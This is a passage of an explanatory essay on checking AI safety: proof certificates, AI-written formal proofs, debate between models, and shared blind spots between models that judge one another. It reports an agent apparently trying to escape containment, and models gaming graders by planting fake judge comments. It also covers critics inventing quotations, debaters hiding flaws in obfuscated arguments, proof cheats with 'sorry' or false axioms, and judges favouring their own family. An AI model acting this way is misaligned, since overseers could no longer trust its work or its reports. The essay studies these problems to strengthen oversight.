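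The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and a route to the internet were available, and OpenAI believes that the habit of communicating grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. Separating these causes would require training several copies of a model, changing one thing at a time, and comparing how often each copy tried to get out.

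In the meantime, a developer can avoid much of the risk by telling a finished model to search for weaknesses without then training it on the results. If the search needs a trained attacker, the attacker should have its own weights, because a shared model like Self-RedTeam's would put the skill of escaping into the model the developer plans to release. Letting agents report that a task is impossible without losing reward would also help, since the impossible tasks caused much of the trouble in July.

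Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since its August plan included training models to be more honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting weaknesses in graders and tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model should continue without structured documentation of why it is safe.

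## Having the system prove or argue that no violation exists

Before a frontier training run continues, OpenAI wants documentation arguing that certain things won't happen. A search that finds no violations supports that argument only to the extent that people trust the system that did the searching. A developer can instead ask the AI system for a *certificate*, which is evidence that no violation exists, in a form that a simple program can check. The developer then has to trust the checking program, but not the system that found the certificate.

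### Covering every trajectory at once

Suppose a drone hovers between two walls, and let x be its distance in metres to the right of the midpoint (negative if it is to the left). Every second its controller halves that distance, and a gust of wind adds u, which is at most 1 metre in either direction. Its next position is

x′ = 0.5x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

The drone starts within 1 metre of the midpoint, and it hits a wall if |x| goes beyond 3. No amount of testing can cover every pattern of gusts over an unlimited flight, but an *invariant set* can. This is a set of states that meets three conditions:

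1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. No single step leads out of it.

The set |x| ≤ 2 meets all three conditions. It contains the starting positions, which lie within 1 metre, and excludes the unsafe ones, which lie beyond 3 metres. If the drone is in the set, its next position satisfies |0.5x + u| ≤ 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so it is still in the set one second later. The drone therefore stays in the set for any number of seconds.

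The check is the same few lines of arithmetic whether the searcher found the number 2 by algebra, trial and error or luck. Some sets look safe but fail the check. For example, |x| ≤ 1 fails the third condition because a drone at 1 metre can drift to 1.5 metres.

Suppose that a gust can actually move the drone 2 metres. From x = 1, the first gust takes it to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and the next to 1.25 + 2 = 3.25, into the wall. The proof was valid, but it falsely assumed that a gust could move the drone by at most 1 metre.

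The same algebra shows how much error the design can tolerate. For gusts of up to d metres, the set |x| ≤ c is invariant when 0.5c + d ≤ c, so c must be at least 2d. Since c can't exceed 3, a certificate exists for any d up to 1.5. A cautious developer would prove the drone safe for gusts of 1.5 metres even if nobody had recorded one above 1.

A coding agent has no such simple equation, because a large neural network chooses its actions. But the developer can send every deletion through a small gate program that resolves each path, including any junctions, and blocks any deletion outside the project folder. The invariant set is then all disk states in which the files outside the project are intact. The developer only has to prove that the gate never allows a deletion that takes the disk out of that set, whatever the agent requests. The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to destroy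 a file, such as overwriting it or running a program that bypasses the gate.

### Letting a neural network guess the certificate

A real controller may have dozens of variables, too many for anyone to guess an invariant set by eye. Researchers often train a neural network to represent the set as a *barrier certificate*. One common form is a function B that is zero or less at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or less to positive in a single step. For the drone, B(x) = |x| − 2 works.

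*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Training makes the network satisfy the conditions at a sample of states but doesn't guarantee that they hold at other states, so a formal verifier must then check the entire space. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, that state is added to the training data and the network is trained again.

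In the drone example, the learner might first propose |x| ≤ 1. The verifier returns a counterexample, a gust that carries the drone from 1 to 1.5. If the learner only expanded its set to include each new point, it would propose 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, approaching 2 but never reaching it. It has to generalise from the counterexamples and propose a larger bound, such as 2 or 2.5. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) says that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier seems unintuitive, but reports that it works on many kinds of problem. The software tool FOSSIL uses this loop to find controllers as well as certificates.

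A counterexample to a certificate shows that the proposed proof has failed, not that the system can violate the constraint. The drone at 1.5 metres is still safe. Some verifiers also reject valid certificates because their test is stricter than necessary. For a common type of network, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the certificate is valid. A rejection then proves that this certificate is wrong, though a different one might still succeed.

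### AI-written proofs about software

Programmers can prove facts about software in the same way, using a language such as Lean, Dafny or Verus whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Few have, because people had to write the proofs by hand, with only partial help from automation. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), earlier systems proved roughly 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted from existing projects in Coq, another proof language.

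Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave ordinary language models formal descriptions of what a program should do and asked for the program and a proof that it met the description. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, which may explain part of the difference, although the tasks also differed. The success rate on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

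Progress in Lean has been faster still. VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, and these are some of the published results on its proofs:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best result in the 2025 paper that introduced VERINA, one attempt | 4.9% proved |
| General-purpose models, 128 attempts | 10.6% to 19.6% proved |
| Model trained to prove code correct, 32 attempts | 68.8% proved |
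| EasyProver, one run | 100% proved or disproved |

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) present EasyProver in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. It runs many copies of Claude Fable 5, with no extra training, and lets each copy hand parts of a proof to others. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. Lean immediately checks each copy's steps, and this feedback seems to matter a great deal. *Eureka* (2026) reports that every agent system in its comparison that revised its work using Lean's messages proved at least 84.7% of VERINA. However, the underlying models also differ, and Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean but without EasyProver.

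On 600 proof tasks from a benchmark of industrial verification, EasyProver proved 588 and disproved 9. A disproof is useful because it shows that the code or its description is wrong. The researchers then built a harder test from programs written in the programming language Rust. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 and disproved none. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that set out a function's full contract. An unproved statement may be true or false, so for nearly half the sample the developer has only a null result.

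### Why nobody has to trust the prover

EasyProver also proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean. A reader can accept the proofs without trusting Fable 5 or even reading them. The researchers fixed each problem's statement in advance and let the model write only the proof. A separate program then recompiled the file and checked that the statement was unchanged.

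That program also blocks the easiest ways to cheat. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished part of a proof with the word "sorry", so the program rejects any file containing that word. The program also allows only approved *axioms*, which are statements a proof can assume without proof. Otherwise the model could add 0 = 1 as an axiom and derive anything from it. Bursuc and colleagues screened their models' answers for similar tricks, including some they had noticed during their experiments.

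Fable 5's training cutoff is not public, so the model may have seen solutions to some competition problems in training. As Ganguly and colleagues point out, this would matter when judging the model's ability, but it can't make a checked proof wrong. The same holds if the model is hostile or copied the proof from a rival. Readers still have to trust Lean's small core, the list of axioms, and the statement being proved.

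### Proving the wrong thing

The statement is the weakest of these three. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found this by having Claude Opus 4.8 fix bugs from 500 real reports in open-source Python projects. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. When the model was given a correct formal specification to prove its fix against, it resolved 95.1% of the bugs, up from 85.0%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with no specification.

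Only 56% of the model's own specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually specified only part of the required behaviour. For the deletion rule, an agent might prove that "every file outside the project still exists after the run". It could still overwrite each of the user's photographs with an empty file of the same name without invalidating the proof.

Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant by an informal request. Their proofs also assume that existing functions behave in certain ways, and they test those assumptions by trying many inputs to find exceptions. Ganguly and colleagues similarly use a set of tests to compare their Rust programs with the Lean translations. So even a machine-checked proof about real software relies partly on searches that found no counterexamples, though these searches cover much narrower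 questions than whether the whole system is safe.

The rule "never deceive the user" has no agreed formal statement that a system could prove it satisfies. Requiring every sentence to be true would forbid fiction but still let the system mislead by omission. Requiring that the user never come away with a false belief would count honest mistakes and careless reading as deception, and checking it would require a model of the user's mind. Reasonable people also disagree about cases such as helping to plan a surprise party. A proof can't settle that disagreement, and if the system chooses the definition, it can choose one that its behaviour already satisfies.

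### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes certificates as the basis for trusting advanced AI. It describes a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Together they produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a full proof or something weaker, such as a limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, but it need not describe everything. Where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the range of possibilities.

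Proofs are most appealing for systems that can outwit their testers. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, but a proof about every possible action holds whether or not the model knows it is being watched. The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong objection, but the results from EasyProver have weakened it considerably.

Critics mostly attack the world model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. A drone's world model may predict ordinary wind very well but leave out a gust strong enough to wreck the drone. Errors can also enter through sensors, memory, planning or the way an action is carried out.

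Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The developer can then claim only that the chance of disaster is below about 1%. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure.

Defenders can reply that the model should include generous margins, as when the drone's developer allows for gusts of 1.5 metres. But if the developer allows for 2 metres, no certificate exists, and the drone can't fly. A world model that allowed for everything people might do with an assistant's answers could rule out every useful assistant in the same way. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models with a measurable error and correct them as they go, which would allow smaller margins.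 It presents this as a vision for future agents, supported by early results on separate parts of the problem.

The argument for certificates is therefore much stronger for narrow software rules, such as the file gate or the wall around a training system, than for rules about an assistant's effects on the world. A file gate that has been proved correct still protects the user's photographs even if a general guarantee is impossible.

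### Debate as a substitute for proof

When nobody can write a rule formally, a person or a model has to judge whether an action breaks it, and the action may be too complicated to judge directly. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, helps the judge by having two copies of the system argue. Alice claims that a plan is acceptable, Bob searches for a flaw in her argument, and they take turns until the judge can decide. Unlike ordinary self-critique, debate rewards Bob for convincing the judge and lets Alice reply.

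A debate about a large piece of code might begin with Bob naming a function that returns a wrong value. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes one step, which relies on an outside library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

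They support it with a result from *complexity theory*, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H be a judge who can do only a moderate amount of work. Working alone, H can answer simple questions. If Alice can supply evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With a debate, H can settle any question q that has the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

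This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H rules in her favour. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. Bob asks her to split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

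Bob can do this only because he knows the right count for every part of the range. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

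In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found a serious problem when the debaters' powers are limited, which they call the *obfuscated argument* problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither side knows where the mistake is.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that the number is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, and supports this by stating that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But identifying which one would narrow down where the factors are, and repeating the process would find them, which no known method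 can do in a practical time.

The judge can't reject an argument just because a critic claims it contains an error but can't locate it, since a dishonest critic can make the same claim about a sound proof. Spot checks don't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds the mistake 2% of the time.

The researchers admit that a judge might learn to recognise the RSA trick, but they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has several convenient falsehoods to build on, none of which looks suspicious. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust an argument only if it is short enough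 to be searched for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up even with a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

### Two attempts at a repair

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then only has to find the bad step, and the judge looks only at the disputed part. They prove that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person could help check a long legal contract by reading a few sentences. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) supports this by measuring the least a judge must read of a debate to decide correctly, which can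 be very little.

The method needs a complete argument that people could check in principle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to reach an answer in a few steps in its own terms, even though the version people could follow is too long for it ever to write down. For example, a coding agent may have learned from millions of examples that a script looks dangerous, but be unable to list steps that show why.

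Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting a claim into parts but change Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She earns more the further off it was, and loses if she gets the direction wrong.

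Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that claim the same way, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw is hidden from her too.

To win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. This means that if each smaller answer changes with probability at most ε, her conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 when two thirds of them do. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold has ρ = 50, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

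The method rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. But an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice without stability, so requiring stability makes the method less useful, not less safe. That tradeoff suits a developer who wants to rely on clearances. However, the guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over the questions asked, so a rare but catastrophic plan could still get through.

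The worst-case bound on Bob's computation is also large. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's gains below this reward, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the reward's inverse, which here is about 17 million before counting other factors. Training may need far less than this bound.

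An early version of this paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The proof of the 2023 paper's main theorem about debate with uncertain human judgements has been checked in Lean.

### Debate in practice

Neither theorem shows that real models will argue well or that real judges will follow their arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the comparison run, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the debate run, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution.

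Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of a fairly small gap. The steady accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

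The critic was not always honest either. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They think that training with debate will lead the players to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the weak judge more reliable, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

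In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. A searcher can therefore find a violation and still fail to convince the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all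 of the benefit came from the first critique, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. These two conditions are tentative because the study covered only five pairs, but a developer can test for both with little effort before relying on a judge.

People may benefit from debate where some models don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Talking to a single model that argued for one side did not help. Weighted voting among several participants raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

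The improvement is real, but guessing would score 50%, and a judge who is right 58% of the time is not accurate enough to clear a dangerous system. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges tended to do better when they relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small. If that holds more widely, a debate about the coding agent should end with something the judge can inspect, such as a list of missing files. All of these experiments also depend on the debaters competing, and two copies of one model might cooperate instead.

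### Models that check their own proofs

Most mathematical arguments are in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one model to write such proofs and another to find faults in them. If the fault-finder were rewarded only for giving bad proofs low marks, it could invent faults to justify those marks, so a further check tests whether the faults it reports are real. Training then rewards the proof-writer for assessing its own work and fixing problems before it submits a proof. As the proofs become harder to judge, the system uses more computing power to check them and trains a better fault-finder on the verdicts.

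The system did well on competition mathematics. But a large neural network has to judge its proofs, so they are not certificates in the sense used for the drone. If the fault-finder and the check on it both overlook a kind of mistake, the system labels the bad proof as good, and later training teaches the same error. Lean would catch that mistake, but only if someone had first translated the statement and the proof into Lean.

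## Blind spots shared by searcher and target

A proof-writer and a fault-finder built from similar models can miss the same mistake without any deception by either. The same can happen with any searcher that resembles its target. A *shared blind spot* is a class of violation that searcher and target both miss for the same reason, so searching longer does little to reveal it.

### How two honest models miss the same thing

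One cause is shared training data. If the text that both models learned from rarely mentions junctions, neither will predict that a deletion can follow one into another directory. Another cause is a shared reward signal. If the grader in training checked only whether a project's tests passed, both models could learn to ignore damage elsewhere on the disk.

The models may also share an idea of what counts as harm, because they learned it from the same written principles. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded how well Mythos Preview followed the company's principles. The card warns that a model may score well for reasons unrelated to those principles if it reasons about situations the way its grader does.

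A searcher can miss a violation by never thinking of the case, or by seeing the case and judging it harmless. A copy of the coding agent may never propose a folder that contains a junction. It may also read a log in which the agent emptied an "old backups" folder outside the project, and conclude that the user would have been glad of the space. (KataGo had both problems with rings, which were rare in its self-play games and which it misjudged when they did occur.)

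A searcher can miss a violation because it never comes across the case or because it doesn't recognise the case as a violation. To find out which, the developer can show the searcher a known violation. If the searcher recognises it, the developer needs a better source of cases. If the searcher approves it, more cases won't help, and the developer needs a different checker or a clearer rule.

### What a second reviewer adds

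Suppose two reviewers each miss a violation with probability m. Let X be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the second. Each has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). Their covariance is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, which is P(both miss) − m². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance:

ρ = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m))

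Rearranging this gives

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, they both miss the same 1% of violations. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, they both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Correlation | Violations that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
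| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer adds only as much as an independent reviewer who misses 64% of violations. A much less able reviewer can therefore be just as useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's.

The formula also applies to a searcher and its target. Suppose that the target mishandles 10% of awkward situations, the searcher overlooks the danger in 10% of awkward situations, and the correlation is again 0.6. The searcher then overlooks 64% of the situations that the target mishandles, so its recall is only 36%, even though it is right about 90% of all the situations. If there was an even chance of a violation before the search, and the search finds nothing, there is still a 39% chance that one exists. A developer who assumed a recall of 90% would estimate that chance at 9%.

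### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting program accepts the majority output. This should make the software much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

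Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million tests.

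Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One program failed on 97 tests, and a program from the other university failed on 94 of the same tests, when less than one shared failure would be expected if their failures were independent. But the second program shared only one of a third program's 427 failures, about as many as expected by chance. The second program would therefore have been a poor check on the first and a reasonable check on the third. Choosing programmers from different universities would not have solved the problem, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

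About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student handled only one of these cases. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes the faults unique to one program and leaves the shared ones. A developer who repeatedly runs the same searcher and fixes what it finds may similarly be left with the blind spots that searcher and target share.

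Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed the experiment. The original paper covers one small program and concludes only that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, which still allows them to be more reliable than one. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification.

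### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

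Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Whatever the cause, a developer loses the benefit of a second opinion. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula above, which also depends on how often one model is right when the other is wrong.

Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first. The paper's regression predicts about 74% agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, compared with about 62% between two models of average accuracy from the same company.

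Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to every option. The chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly. For instance, two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

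Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that developers use as searchers and judges.

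They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

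Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, it marks that answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they couldn't give credit for right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A developer who uses a predecessor to judge a more capable successor could face both problems.

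These studies used models from early 2025 or before, and exam questions are very different from safety violations. Because the studies gave the models every case to judge, they are evidence about shared misjudgement but don't measure how often two models fail to think of the same case.

### Preferring one's own family's work

Researchers have also tested whether models favour their own work or that of related models. In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles and tended to favour their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved.

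On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Anthropic ran a similar test for the Mythos Preview card. Several Claude models scored records of an agent's work for safety on a ten-point scale. A small Claude model had produced all the records, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another company's model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured the records labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the shift was under 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism.

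*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a much stronger preference. Eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions without being told who wrote them. Models placed answers from their own family 1.27 places closer to first than other models placed the same answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, more advanced models showed no less self-preference, and sometimes more.

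These results need not conflict, because the tests varied different things. Anthropic changed only the name of the author and kept the text the same, so its test couldn't detect a preference for Claude's style or reasoning. The medical study hid the names and left the style in place. Quality can also mislead, since a judge may favour its family's work because the work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem at length. (Self-attribution bias is a separate effect again, since it depends on where in the conversation an action appears.)

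Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a related reader understands a model better. A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes a model's internal activity in English and a second part that turns the description back into activity. Denamganaï used the second part as the reader, to decide which of several accounts of a conversation fitted the description. For a Qwen model, a reader from another model family did no worse than the one trained alongside the describer. For a Gemma model, the related reader did better on one version of the test. The test concerns private habits of language, so its results are only weak evidence about whether a judge would be lenient.

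None of these tests measures shared blind spots directly. A Claude judge that lacks any knowledge of junctions will approve the same deletion whichever company's name is on the record, so it would show no favouritism in Anthropic's test and still miss the violation every time. A judge could also score its own family's style higher while flagging every violation in that family's work.

### Ways to make the misses less alike

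The most obvious remedy is to use a searcher from another developer. This costs money, may mean sharing confidential material, and may leave the developer with a less capable searcher. Judging by the medical study, it should remove some favouritism. The evidence that it reduces joint misses is weaker, because Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer accounted for only a few points of the agreement.

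Measuring the overlap in what searchers miss is better than relying on the company's name. Suppose two searchers each miss 20 of 200 planted violations, and 13 of these are the same. The pair then misses 6.5% of the violations, and the correlation between their misses is (0.065 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.6. Pairing the first searcher with a third that misses 40 of the 200, but shares only four of the first one's misses, would work much better, leaving 2% undetected.

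That measurement can't support claims about extremely rare misses. By the rule of three, showing that two searchers jointly miss fewer than one violation in a million would take about three million known violations without a joint miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that experiments can't establish that the versions in N-version programming fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

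A developer can also train a copy of the target differently, for example on other data or with a different reward. This costs far less than building a new model, but the copy keeps most of what the original learned. Kim and colleagues' data include a text-only Llama model and a version based on it that also handles images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Self-play with a single set of weights is an extreme case, since the attacker and defender are the same network. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough either.

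Tools that supply outside evidence do better where they apply. A program that compares lists of files will report a missing photograph whether or not any model's training covered junctions. But the developer has to build the tool, and it works only for rules that a program can check. It also needs a test that triggers the violation, and random generation can sometimes produce one that nobody thought of. Knight and Leveson's random tests exposed faults that several programmers had shared. However, the program that failed 37 times in a million would fail on average only once in about 27,000 random tests, and the researchers could recognise the failures only because they had a trusted program to compare with.

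Access to a model's internals might reveal something that its words leave out. In another of Denamganaï's experiments, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could detect when this had happened. The written descriptions of the same activity never mentioned the hint, and models that read them recovered little of the information. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, and usually only the developer has the necessary access. A probe also can't detect information that the model lacks. For example, an agent that has never learned about junctions has no internal signal that a path leads through one.

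People can also write scenarios, though this takes time and expertise. They may know about hazards that are rare in training data, such as how one company arranges its backups. But they may share some of the model's blind spots, because models learn from human writing, and people working separately can miss the same thing, as the students who forgot the same angle did. Reports of real accidents are a useful addition because they don't depend on anyone's imagination. It is still unclear how much human-written scenarios reduce joint misses, but a developer could find out by counting the violations that only those scenarios reveal.

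### The case for a related searcher

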